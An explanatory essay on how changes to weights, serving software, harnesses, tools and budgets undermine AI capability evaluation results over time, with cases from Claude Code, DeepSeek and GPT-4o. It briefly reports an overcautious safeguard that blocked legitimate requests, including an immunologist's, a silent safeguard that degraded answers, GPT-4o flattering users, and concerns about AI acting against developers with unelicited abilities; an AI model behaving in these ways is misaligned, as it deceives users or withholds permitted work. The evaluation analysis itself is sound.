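# How long a deployed AI model's conditions can be treated as fixed when measuring its capabilities

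## The parts of a deployed AI system and what it means to treat them as fixed

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do, such as fix a bug in an unfamiliar codebase or break into a computer network. AI developers run these tests before they release a model, and government institutes and independent firms run their own. The results inform decisions about whether to release, regulate or buy AI systems. Each test covers one setup over a short time, but people rely on the result for months afterwards, while most AI products keep changing.

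Suppose an outside firm tests a coding assistant in January. The firm reports the model's name and that the assistant solved 72% of a set of programming tasks. In July, a bank cites the report when deciding whether to let the assistant work on its code. The model still has the same name, but the vendor has since rewritten the software that guides it through a task, connected it to web search and moved it to faster serving software. Because of these changes, it is unclear whether the 72% still describes how well the assistant performs.

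In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, the coding assistant made by the AI company Anthropic, complained for six weeks that its work had got worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains that the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, had not changed. Anthropic had made three changes to the product around the model. On 4 March, for example, it lowered the default amount of reasoning the model did before answering. Anthropic writes in its postmortem that its internal tests did not at first reproduce the problems.

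### What the system consists of

A deployed system is the model plus everything that shapes its behaviour in use. Five of its parts matter for measurement, and so do its surroundings.

- Weights: the developer changes these by releasing a new snapshot, meaning one unchanging version of the weights. If the developer publishes them, anyone with enough hardware can alter them too.
- Serving software: these are the programs that run the weights on particular chips and return the output, along with any filters on what goes in and out. The hosting company controls them, and it may not be the company that trained the model.
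- Harness (also called scaffolding): this is the software that lets a model carry out a task, with its prompts, control loop, memory, retries and tool interfaces. The product's vendor can change it, and a customer can build a new one.
- Tools: customers and users connect the system to search engines, code interpreters or company databases, and the businesses that run those services can alter or withdraw them.
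- Budget: this is what the system may spend on a task in time, money, attempts or tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes). The vendor sets defaults and limits, and a user can often pay for more.
- Surroundings: these include the users, their requests, the websites and files the system meets, and other AI systems. Nobody controls them as a whole.

Researchers define the system they are testing in different ways. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) separates a system's "identity conditions", such as its architecture, parameters and version, from its "operational context", which includes settings, tools, budget and hardware. On that view, the July assistant is the same system as the January assistant, running in new circumstances. *Artifact-to-Capability* (2026), a study of agents that develop their own skills and code,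 treats the whole frozen system as the unit because one component can override another. For example, one of an agent's skills may produce the right answer, and the script that chooses between skills may then discard it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* likewise treats a test of an agent as a test of the harness and the model together, and by that standard the July assistant is a different system from the one the firm tested.

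The right boundary depends on what the reader wants to know. The bank will use the whole product, so it needs a result about the whole product. Someone worried about what thieves could do with stolen weights has good reason to focus on the weights, since the thieves would build their own harness.

### The score as a function

The dependence on all these conditions is easier to see in symbols:

S = f(weights, serving, harness, tools, budget, surroundings)

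Here f is the test, including its tasks and scoring rule, and S is the average score the system would get if it took the test many times. A report that names only the model specifies one of the six arguments. If the vendor runs two serving setups, three versions of the harness, two sets of tools and three budget levels, there are 36 configurations (2 × 3 × 2 × 3) with the same model name, even before counting different surroundings, and the 72% is the score for only one of them.

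Metrology, the science of measurement, calls this problem definitional uncertainty. The International Vocabulary of Metrology (Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology [JCGM], 2012) defines it as the part of measurement uncertainty that comes from the finite detail in the definition of what one is measuring. The total uncertainty cannot be smaller than this part. The January firm could run its test a thousand times and measure the score of its own configuration very precisely, but a reader who knows only the model's name would still not know which of the 36 configurations the firm had tested.

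An evaluator also cannot measure the effect of each part separately and add the effects up. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) points out that a harness that keeps track of progress and retries failed actions may let a model finish a long task that it never completes in a simpler harness. The same harness might add nothing for a model that fails at the first step. So even if a vendor publishes an honest list of its changes since January, the bank cannot correct the old score from that list alone.

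Fuller reports would help. OpenAI recommends that evaluators state the model, its reasoning setting, its tools, harness and safeguards, and the budget in turns, tokens, retries, time and cost. This list covers most of the relevant conditions, but it omits the serving software and how long the result should hold. OpenAI also makes an exception for security and confidentiality, and that exception could be broad.

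### Snapshot evaluation, period of analysis and fixity

A snapshot evaluation tests one configuration at one time. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues say that generalising from such a test means assuming that a released model produces the same probability distribution of outputs for a given input, for every user and at every date. They call this assumption "temporal and user invariance" and argue that features such as memory are eroding it.

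The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* states the working rule for treating a system as fixed: an evaluation stays valid until the next discrete update, and then evaluators test again. The rule is sound if "update" means a change to anything that determines the system's behavior. If it means only new weights, the rule fails in cases like Claude Code's, where code quality fell even though the weights stayed the same.

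The period of analysis is how long someone means a result to hold. Readers set it as much as testers do. A bank that relies in July on a test from January has chosen a period of at least six months, whether or not the testers intended that.

A condition has fixity if, over the period of analysis, it changes too little to make a given claim false or unsupported. A change large enough to do that is a material change. "Fixity" is a working term, since AI evaluation has no settled word for the idea. The closest is the invariance that Pacchiardi and colleagues describe, but it is stricter, because any shift in the distribution of outputs violates it. Whether a condition has fixity depends on the claim. If new serving software lowered the coding assistant's score from 72% to 70%, the claim that it solves more than 60% of the tasks would still be true, but the claim that it beats a rival scoring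 71% would not. The new software would be a material change only for the second claim.

Instrument makers state rated operating conditions, which JCGM describes as generally specifying intervals of values within which an instrument performs as designed. The maker of a laboratory balance, for example, promises good readings as long as the room temperature stays within a certain range. An AI evaluator could do the same for a token budget by testing at several levels and stating the range over which the capability claim holds. This is harder for harnesses because they don't lie on a scale, so similar scores with two harnesses are little evidence of how the model would score with a third.

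A capability claim also needs to state the range of surroundings it covers. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of self-driving cars, which companies test in particular places, on particular roads and in particular weather. The paper treats those conditions as part of the safety claim, so extending the claim to a new city requires new evidence. Likewise, extending a coding assistant's score on small open-source projects to other kinds of projects requires new evidence.

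### Why two scores can differ

Suppose the January firm tests the assistant again in July and gets 66%. *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, by the Google engineers Mullen and Gunderman (2026), describes developers in a similar position, who see a benchmark score move by a few points and have no idea why. The system or the test may have changed, or the difference may be due to chance, since a model's output varies from run to run.

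Write x₁ and x₂ for the full configuration in January and July, f₁ and f₂ for the test as it stood in each month, and ε₁ and ε₂ for the luck in each run. The difference between the two observed scores then splits exactly into three terms:

S₂ − S₁ = [f₂(x₁) − f₁(x₁)] + [f₂(x₂) − f₂(x₁)] + [ε₂ − ε₁]

The term f₂(x₁) − f₁(x₁) compares the January system's results on the two tests, so it isolates the change in the test. The term f₂(x₂) − f₂(x₁) compares the two systems' results on the July test, so it isolates the change in the system. Any remaining difference is due to chance. Separating the terms requires running x₁ in July, so someone must have kept the old configuration in working order.

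METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, enlarged its set of test tasks and moved to different evaluation software. It announced the change and re-evaluated models under the new setup, a practice that OpenAI holds up as an example. Changes handled less carefully are easy to miss. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of its attempts at a task, and so has about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row. Its chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts is about 98%. If a firm reported the 98% figure in January and the 42% figure in July, the agent would seem to have become much worse even though it had not changed.

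Results can vary a surprising amount by chance. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes two identical runs over 20 cases that differed by 0.056 in accuracy. An AI judge regrading the same items, at the setting meant to minimise randomness, changed its verdict on 16.2% of them. When the researchers repeated an identical comparison on another benchmark, the measured gap between its arms had a median spread of 14.4 percentage points. On a test that noisy, a fall from 72% to 66% would not be evidence of a real change.

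They propose reporting a difference only when it exceeds a noise term, built from the gap between the highest and lowest scores in repeated runs plus a small allowance for rounding. This rule may be too cautious, because the gap can grow but not shrink as runs are added. An evaluator who tests more will therefore find it harder to report a real change.

Metrology separates these sources of variation by specifying which conditions stay the same. Under repeatability conditions, as JCGM defines them, the procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location stay the same, and the measurements are repeated within a short period. The remaining spread is an estimate of luck. Under reproducibility conditions, the locations, operators and measuring systems differ, so the spread also reflects who did the testing and with what equipment. Intermediate precision falls between the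 two and applies to measurements made over an extended period with the same procedure and location, while other conditions may change. A firm that repeats its January test in July is closest to this case. For both intermediate precision and reproducibility, JCGM advises stating which conditions changed and which did not, as far as practical.

All of these definitions assume measurements on "the same or similar objects". They describe how closely repeated measurements agree when the object doesn't change. If the assistant has changed since January, the evaluator has measured two different objects, and the gap between the two scores isn't imprecision. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025) ran into this problem when it set out to repeat software engineering studies that had used commercial models. It adopted the standard computing definitions of reproducibility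 and replicability, and found that changes to the models fitted neither.

The meanings of "repeatability" and "reproducibility" also vary in AI research. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) defines repeatability as agreement between answers to an identical prompt, and reproducibility as agreement across rewordings of the question. On 13 of 15 questions, GPT-5's answers agreed more across rewordings than across repeats of an identical prompt. This would be an odd result in a metrology laboratory, where varying more conditions normally widens the spread. A reader who sees "reproducible" in an evaluation report should check what the evaluators varied.

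### What a system can do and what it tends to do

A capability is what a system can do, and its behaviour is what it tends to do. Tests measure only performance, so evaluators have to infer the capability behind it. In an example from *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024), the share of mazes an agent solves is its performance, and the largest maze it can reliably solve is a capability.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the distinction a mathematical form. For a capability they use a standard model from educational testing:

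P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the system's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, a is how sharply success depends on the gap between ability and difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. More ability always helps, but a system can have too much or too little of a tendency. The formula for tendencies therefore multiplies two such curves, one rising and one falling, so that success is likely only when the tendency lies within a band. For example, suppose a system must choose between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth most on average, at $15. A reckless system takes the 1% chance and an overcautious one takes the $10, though both may be able to do the arithmetic. In tests on six families of models, ability and tendency together predicted success better than either did alone.

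A change after release can therefore alter a system's behaviour without changing its capability. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to be less wordy to Claude Code's system prompt, the standing text that a model receives before the user's request. Combined with other prompt changes, the instruction reduced code quality, and Anthropic withdrew it four days later. The model's weights could still support better work during that time. A new tool can instead expand the range of tasks a system can do without changing how it usually behaves.

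Findings about behaviour and capability go out of date differently because they describe different values of the score function. Behaviour is the score at the settings in which people use the system. Capability is closer to the highest score that any available harness and set of tools can get from the same weights within a stated budget. Evaluators search for this highest score through a process called elicitation, but they can rarely be sure they have found it. If performance is still improving after they have done as much elicitation as they can, OpenAI advises them to report the result as a lower bound.

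If the weights and the tasks stay the same and the old harnesses remain available, each new harness can only raise the model's maximum performance across harnesses or leave it unchanged. So a January finding that a model can do something should still hold in July, while a finding that it cannot may be out of date by then. A finding about behaviour, however, could shift in either direction the next time the vendor changes the prompt.

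## How evaluators choose which conditions to hold fixed

Evaluators need to know what a result is supposed to show before they can decide what to hold fixed. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (Zhu, Sun et al., 2026) gives the example of two models that score 62 and 58 on the same benchmark. The gap is evidence about the models if both ran in the same harness with the same tools and budget. But if each model ran in a harness built to suit it, the scores compare two complete systems, and evaluators can't tell how much of the gap is due to the models.

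On their account, an evaluator decides which parts belong to the thing under test and whether to match everything else or vary it on purpose. Any other difference that is neither matched nor deliberately varied confounds the result. What a change means therefore depends on what is under test. Rewriting the coding assistant's system prompt shows how robust the model is if only the model is under test, but it creates a different candidate if the whole assistant is.

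*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) recommends stating which capability a run measures and what its success would imply. The paper mentions two well-known AI coding demonstrations, Anthropic's C compiler and Cursor's browser, where it was unclear what they were meant to measure.

### What "can" holds constant

The philosopher David Lewis argued in *The Paradoxes of Time Travel* (1976) that to say something can happen is to say that it is compatible with certain facts, and that context determines which facts. For example, he could speak Finnish, unlike an ape, given the facts about his larynx and nervous system, but not given that he had never learned the language. A report that a model can fix a certain kind of bug is ambiguous in the same way unless it specifies the harness and tools.

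Garrett (2026), in *Concluding Notes on "The Paradoxes of Time Travel"*, assumes that by "compatible" Lewis meant logically compatible, and offers counterexamples to the theory on that reading. In one, Garrett can't speak Finnish, having never learnt it, yet there is no logical contradiction in speaking a language one has never learnt. Mere possibility is also too weak a standard for AI models, because a program that picks every word at random could, with enough luck, print a correct patch for any bug.

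The philosophers Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, therefore require reliability. Roughly, they hold that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". More fully:

A model can do X if and only if there is some set of background conditions in which, across tasks of type X, it reliably succeeds at X when aiming at X best explains its output.

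Harding and Sharadin suggest a behavioural test for whether a model "tried", so the word doesn't imply that the model has intentions. The output should change when the evaluator changes something that matters to the task, and stay the same when the change is irrelevant. Suppose a model answers "57" when asked for 23 + 34. If it is adding, replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer, and replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" should not. A model instructed to print 57 whatever the question also gets the sum right but fails the first check. The evaluator discards answers on which the model wasn't trying and measures how often it succeeded on the rest.

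In this account, evaluators judge what a model "would" do by holding the model and B constant while the tasks vary. Harding and Sharadin identify the model with its architecture and weights, so a fine-tuned version counts as a new model. B includes everything else, including prompts, filters and the rule for choosing each next token. But B stays constant only within one round of testing. The definition requires only that the model succeed under *some* set of conditions, so the evaluator can try another B after a failure.

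Harding and Sharadin admit that the line between model and conditions is largely a convention. They suggest treating any feature that stays the same across all evaluations as part of the model. By that rule, if every evaluator tested the assistant in the vendor's harness, the harness would be part of the model they measured, and rewriting the harness would produce a different model.

Ability can be defined more narrowly for a product in use. The evaluator holds fixed whatever the developer fixes and varies only what users can vary, which in a web application is mostly the prompt. If a perfect filter blocked some harmful output, the deployed system would be unable to produce it, even though the model inside it still could.

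### A tool added later

Suppose that in January the assistant cannot fix bugs involving a software library released after its training ended. In April the vendor connects it to web search, and it fixes them by reading the library's documentation. The model's weights have not changed. Did the model have this capability in January?

On a literal reading of the definition, the January model had the capability, because it would have succeeded under some set of conditions, even though nobody had put them together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) makes a similar point about people, using the example of a trained tennis player who is miles from a court and has no racquet. She has the general ability to serve but lacks the specific ability, since she can't serve where she is. The entry also separates narrow abilities, which depend only on someone's internal constitution,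 from wide ones, which also depend on their surroundings. The January and April models are identical inside, so on this view they have the same narrow abilities, and web search changed only the wide ones. The comparison is imperfect because the tennis player has served many times, whereas in January nobody had seen this model use a search engine.

The literal reading also credits models with work that other models do. Suppose the vendor had instead connected the assistant to a service where a stronger model writes the patch, and the assistant only forwards the bug report and returns the reply. The assistant would pass the behavioural test for trying, because the patch would change if the bug were different but not if the same bug were reported in other words. Its weights would then count as having the capability, as would the weights of any model that can forward a message.

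Harding and Sharadin exclude rigged setups, such as a prompt that already contains the answer, with the condition on trying, but that doesn't help in the assistant's case. They also say that it makes sense to treat a model and the software around it as a new model once the software is complex enough, but they don't say how complex it has to be. In practice, an evaluator has to state what B may include. If B covers only the tools connected in January, the assistant gained the capability in April. If B covers any search tool that a customer could have connected by July, the assistant had the capability from the start and the January test missed it.

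### Stored capability and assistance

A different approach is to count how much work a system needs and how much help it gets. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind, defines the least work

w(r, q, λ)

that a system needs to reach performance level q. Here r is its stored state, such as its weights, and λ is the greatest length of the instructions or data that the evaluator may supply with the task. The system knows how to reach q within a work budget b if w(r, q, λ) ≤ b.

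With this notation, Sunehag can separate changes that look alike from outside. A chess engine may find a good move faster because someone gives it a hint about the position. The hint is assistance, which changes the input but not r. The engine may also find the move faster because its developers added an endgame table, a stored list of results for positions with few pieces. The table changes r, and the engine will still have it in the next game.

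In one of Sunehag's examples, a program searches for a secret string of n bits by testing candidates in order, and it may receive the first λ bits in advance. In the worst case it needs 2^(n − λ) tests. For a 20-bit string, that is 1,048,576 tests without help and 1,024 with the first ten bits. An observer who didn't know the program had received those ten bits would think it about a thousand times more efficient than it is.

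Whether something counts as help depends on where the evaluator draws the system's boundary, and Sunehag keeps that boundary fixed throughout a comparison. The prompts that the harness writes are outside input if the boundary surrounds only the assistant's model, but the system's own work if it surrounds the whole product. This distinction affects how long a result lasts, because a snapshot keeps whatever it stores, while someone has to provide help again each time. After April, the assistant's success with the new library depends on the search service and on the documentation staying online.

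Outside evaluators can't calculate w for a commercial model, because they would have to find the least work over every permitted input. They can still report what they supplied with each task and what the system already contained.

### What a score assumes

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, argue that anyone who treats a score as evidence of capability is already relying on a theory of what capability is. Most benchmarks report an average. In doing so they follow classical test theory, which treats a score as a true value plus random errors that average out to zero. Jo and Wilson think this is a reasonable way to model people, but that AI systems also make errors that depend systematically on their conditions. They therefore write the score φ on a question as

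φ = θ + s(x) + r(h) + g(c) + … + ε

where θ is the system's ability on that question and ε is luck. The other terms are shifts due to the wording x, settings h such as the amount of randomness in the output, and context c such as the system prompt. (This r is a function and has nothing to do with Sunehag's stored state.)

Suppose the January firm used the same system prompt, c₀, in every run. Every score then included the shift g(c₀), so repeating the test could not separate it from θ. If the vendor changes the prompt to c₁, the expected score changes by g(c₁) − g(c₀) even if the ability stays the same. Averaging over many prompts would have recovered θ only if their shifts cancelled out. Jo and Wilson make the same assumption about question wordings and concede that the true distribution of natural wordings is unknowable. Their additive model is also a simplification, since the parts of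 a deployed system interact.

They then analysed the results of seven open models on eight tasks under four theories of capability. Averages and a statistical model from educational testing mostly gave the same rankings, but the details differed. One AI model had the same accuracy on two tasks but a lower ability estimate on the one with easier questions. In another comparison, adding "world knowledge" as a separate skill raised the models' estimated social reasoning, because a bad film recommendation could now be due to a lack of world knowledge instead of poor social reasoning.

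Jo and Wilson propose that evaluators fill in a card with each result, including which factors they averaged over or held fixed. In their own study, Jo and Wilson varied the wording but held the output settings fixed and left out long earlier conversations. Someone reusing their results for a chatbot with months of stored conversation could see from the card that the study hadn't covered that case.

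### Matching the harness to the claim

OpenAI's May 2026 playbook for outside evaluators contains a table that matches three kinds of claim to three choices of harness.

An evaluator may claim capability under strong elicitation, meaning that a system can do tasks of type X when the setup draws out its best credible performance. For this kind of claim, OpenAI recommends using the strongest harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use. The evaluator should explain why that setup is a credible stand-in for the capability claimed.

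In a controlled comparison, which tests whether one system outperforms another, evaluators keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same. They run both systems either in one shared harness or in a small set of standard harnesses chosen beforehand. OpenAI gives METR as an example, because it uses the same tasks, scoring method and few harnesses within each batch of results it reports together.

To test a claim that safeguards are robust, the evaluator uses the strongest attack that the relevant kind of adversary could credibly mount. OpenAI warns that a weak attack shows only that the safeguards resist simple prompting, while an attack with an unrealistic budget can exaggerate the danger.

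The advice on comparing models is the most open to dispute. Harding and Sharadin argue that identical conditions can be unfair, because a prompt that suits one model may lower another's performance. They would test each model under its own best conditions. OpenAI accepts that a harness tailored to each system and task would be ideal for elicitation, but considers it impractical. Zhu and colleagues would use separate leaderboards for comparisons in a shared harness and comparisons of separately optimised systems, because they regard the two as answers to different questions. That seems right. An evaluator can also archive a shared harness and reuse it later, whereas a comparison of vendors' best setups is out of date as soon as one vendor finds a better one.

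A shared harness may favor some models over others. For coding agents, OpenAI suggests using Codex CLI, its own open-source product, as the shared harness. Zhu and colleagues caution that developers may design a production harness around one model, so testing another model in it measures how well that model fits the harness.

OpenAI's table also omits how long the chosen setup is expected to remain the strongest credible one. Readers need this information because the setup that "a capable user would reasonably use" in July may not have existed in January.

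### Fixing, varying and bounding

An evaluator who expects a condition to change can hold it fixed and name it, vary it and report the range, or set it at the worst credible value.

Holding a condition fixed is the easiest option. The firm reports that the assistant scored 72% in version 2.3 of the harness with 200,000 tokens per task. Zhu and colleagues compare this to a wind tunnel, where engineers can compare two wing shapes fairly in the same airflow, but the result isn't guaranteed to hold in other conditions. When the vendor releases version 2.4, the 72% is still accurate for version 2.3, but customers may no longer use that version. Zhu and colleagues recommend a bridge evaluation, which means running a few of the same systems under both the old and new setups. If the scores all shift by about the same amount and the ranking holds, the tester can link the old and new results. Otherwise,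 the results belong to separate series.

Evaluators may also fail to hold constant a condition they think they have fixed. For instance, Microsoft's Azure service can block a request under its content policy, and a scorer that checks only answers would record the block as the model's failure.

Evaluators can learn how much a condition matters by varying it. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, ran six models on four safety benchmarks, directly and in three harnesses, for 60,112 scored evaluations. The benchmarks concern behaviour, such as bias and flattery, but the method would work for capabilities too. Averaged over models and benchmarks, two of the harnesses changed the results by less than two percentage points. The third, map-reduce, lowered measured safety by 7.3 points. It splits a question among several calls to the model and then combines the answers.

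That average combined large changes in opposite directions. On the flattery benchmark, map-reduce lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Llama 4 by 18.8. Gringras also found that the harness had removed the answer options from most of the split-up questions, so it had changed the test's format as well as how the model worked. Gringras built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, which is a reason to want an independent replication. Gringras estimated the reliability of a single combined safety score at 0.251 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. The interval is too wide to show whether such a score would be useless or very good, and Gringras concludes that evaluators need to test each configuration separately.

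Varying conditions requires more runs, so testing all 36 of the assistant's configurations costs roughly 36 times as much as testing one, if each costs about the same to run. The resulting range also covers only the conditions the evaluator tried. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that no finite set of variations can show that a system is robust in every setting where people might use it.

Evaluators can set a condition at its worst credible value, a limit that later changes are unlikely to pass, so that they don't need a new test for each change within it. The worst value depends on the claim. If the concern is that the assistant could help a criminal, the evaluator uses the largest budget and the best tools a criminal could get. A bank that worries about the assistant failing at its job should test it with the smallest budget and the plainest tools.

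Tests at the limit of credible conditions are expensive and can make a system look more dangerous or less useful than it is in ordinary use. They also depend on a forecast of which conditions are credible, and that forecast may be wrong. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software vulnerabilities. When researchers built a new harness, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt.

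Bounding works best for a condition like the budget, where the evaluator usually knows which direction is worse. Harnesses can't be ranked this way, as the opposite effects of map-reduce show, so evaluators have to search for the worst one separately for each model. Even then, the worst values of the individual parts may not make the worst combination.

### Two claims about the coding assistant

Suppose the January firm wants to make two claims that will hold until the end of July. One is that the assistant's model solves more of the test tasks than a rival's model when both run in the same setup. The other is that no customer can get the assistant to break into a defended company network without human help. The table shows a reasonable way to treat each part of the system for each claim.

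| Part | "Solves more tasks than the rival" | "Cannot break into a defended network" |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Fix: name both snapshots | Fix: name the snapshot and test any new one |
| Serving software | Fix: keep each model's host and settings the same | Worst value: switch the filters off, in case someone gets round them |
| Harness | Fix: use one archived version for both | Worst value: use the strongest that a skilled attacker could build by July |
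| Tools | Fix: give both models the same set | Worst value: connect every useful tool a customer could add by July |
| Budget | Vary: test at three levels and report whether the lead holds | Worst value: spend as much as an attacker would |
| Surroundings | Fix: use saved copies of websites and files | Vary: try many network designs and report each result |

Most of the comparison column says "fix", and that is safe because the claim itself refers to the shared setup. If the vendor releases a new harness in March, the January result still correctly describes the two models in the old one. The bank may find it less useful, but it hasn't become false. (A comparison of the two products as sold would be more fragile, because each vendor's harness and tools would then be part of what the firm was comparing.)

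The claim about breaking into networks has no such protection, because it covers whatever customers do before August. If a customer builds a better harness than the firm foresaw, the firm's evidence no longer supports the claim, even if the vendor has changed nothing.

### Why "cannot" depends on more conditions

In terms of Harding and Sharadin's definition, the two kinds of claim have opposite forms:

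- M can do X: there is some B in which M reliably succeeds.
- M cannot do X: in every B, M fails to succeed reliably.

Reliable success in one of the assistant's 36 configurations is enough to support the "can" claim. To support "cannot", the evaluator has to show failure in all 36. If the vendor then adds one harness and one set of tools, the number of configurations rises to 72 (2 × 4 × 3 × 3), and half of them are untested. The "can" claim still holds after these additions, as long as the weights are the same and somebody can still put together one working configuration.

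Sunehag finds the same asymmetry for work. A single successful run proves that a task takes at most as much work as that run used, but proving that the task takes at least a certain amount requires showing that no permitted input leads to success with less.

Failures are weak evidence even within one configuration. If the firm makes 100 independent attempts at the break-in and all of them fail, the success rate could still be up to about 3% per attempt, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker who made another 100 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

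A failure may also have nothing to do with ability. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* lists refusals, faulty infrastructure and CAPTCHAs as incidental obstacles that can stop an agent. Harding and Sharadin argue that safety training mostly changes how often a model tries to do harmful things, and has little effect on how often it succeeds when it tries. Under their procedure the firm would discard the refusals, so if the model refused in 95 of the 100 trials, only the other five would count.

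In a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can't put an upper limit on a model's capabilities, because there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation has been good enough. They allow that evaluations may support claims about misuse, since evaluators then don't have to find everything the model could do, as long as they are better than attackers at drawing it out. Evaluators may manage this if they have a version without safety training or can fine-tune the model for the task.

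But that advantage depends on attackers not getting the weights. If the weights leak in May, attackers can fine-tune them too, and the January finding is no longer supported, even though the model and the product haven't changed. A "cannot" claim can therefore depend on the vendor's security as well as on the six parts in the table. Barnett and Thiergart are more pessimistic about AI systems that act on their own against their developers' wishes, since these systems might use abilities that no human tester had elicited.

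They are right about an unqualified "cannot". A narrower claim is easier to defend, such as that a named team with named tools spent $50,000 and did not get the assistant to break in. Where nobody can establish an upper limit, *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* recommends reporting results with their cost, so that readers can judge whether more money would have helped. The firm would still have to argue that no attacker will do better before August. If the price of running the model halves by then, $50,000 will buy twice as many attempts.

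"Can" claims have limits too. A model may succeed by recalling a memorised answer, which shows little about new tasks. The bank also wants to know whether the product will fix most of its bugs in July, and a "can" claim doesn't establish that. The vendor could withdraw a tool or cut the default budget in the meantime, and the product might then fail at tasks that its model can still do. Even the "can" claim assumes that the weights are the ones the firm tested, and a customer who sees only the model's name may have no way to check.

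## How the model behind an unchanged name can change

A developer using a hosted model names it in each request to the provider's API, and the reply usually carries the same name. Several steps between the request and the reply are hidden from the developer, and the provider can change any of them without changing the name. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) call such a change a silent update if it materially affects users and the provider doesn't publicly disclose it.

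The vendor of the coding assistant may rent its model from another company in this way. If so, the assistant could change between January and July without the vendor doing anything or noticing.

### From a model name to an answer

The provider first looks up which snapshot the name stands for. If the name is an alias, it can point to different snapshots over time. Google, for example, has aliases that always lead to the latest stable version of a Gemini model. DeepSeek has offered a model under the name deepseek-chat since May 2024. Abraham and Bucknall traced ten documented releases behind that name over nineteen months, or about one every two months. A test of deepseek-chat at the start of that period therefore measured a different model from the one available at the end.

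A developer can avoid this by calling a pinned snapshot, if the provider offers one. AI Central's *Nothing Lasts Forever*, a 2026 newsletter article, contrasts two providers' policies. Anthropic documents its pinned names as frozen, so a request for claude-opus-4-8 will never go to that model's successor. OpenAI's Sol, Terra and Luna names stand for levels of capability, and the model behind each can change.

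Pinning works only until the provider retires the snapshot. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2026, less than a year after releasing it. The company guarantees sixty days' notice of a retirement, but once the model is retired, an evaluator may be unable to rerun an old configuration for comparison. Other hosts sometimes keep a model for longer. Amazon's Bedrock service listed Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic had withdrawn it from its own API, but a rerun there would have used different serving software.

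Once the provider has found the snapshot, it routes the request to a group of servers. These may differ, since a large provider often runs the same weights on several kinds of chip. Routing can also send a request to another model. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, automatic checks redirected requests that looked risky, in fields such as cybersecurity and biology, to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic expected this in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to ilSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5*, but users soon reported many false alarms. One of these users was an immunologist who had used standard cancer terminology.

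Another safeguard in Fable 5 worsened its answers to requests about developing advanced AI, with no notice to the user. Anthropic made the safeguard visible after criticism. Before then, an evaluator testing the model on AI development could have recorded a low score with no sign that the safeguard was responsible.

The provider may also add a system prompt before the request and filter both the request and the reply. Changing the system prompt alone can change the model's behaviour, as happened in Claude Code. Filters vary by host. Microsoft's Azure applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own API does not, so the same GPT-5 model can answer a question through OpenAI's API but not through Azure.

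Servers can run the same model at different numerical precisions. Many models use 16 bits for each weight, and a host can save memory by rounding them to 8 or 4 bits (quantisation). For a model with 120 billion weights, going from 16 bits to 4 reduces the storage from 240 gigabytes to 60. The rounding slightly shifts the probabilities of possible next tokens. The most likely token usually stays the same, but if two candidates are nearly tied, their order can flip.

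Servers also process many users' requests in batches. Batch size can affect the order in which a chip adds numbers, and because computers round as they go, the order affects the last digits of the result. The same request can therefore produce slightly different probabilities depending on how busy the server is. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues repeatedly sent the single letter "x" to GPT-4.1 over two weeks and found that the next-token probabilities fluctuated around a steady average (*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, 2025).

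Temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token, but even setting it to zero doesn't remove the variation from batching. In a long coding task, one different token near the start can lead to a different patch. Usually, this only adds random variation to the score.

### Three cases from 2025

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, its chatbot, during the model's first year. Each involved new post-training, the stage in which developers shape a model's behaviour after it has learned from large amounts of text. In April 2025, OpenAI changed the weights behind the GPT-4o name, and the updated model flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training signal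 based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check.

Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. It didn't proactively announce the update because it expected the effect to be subtle.

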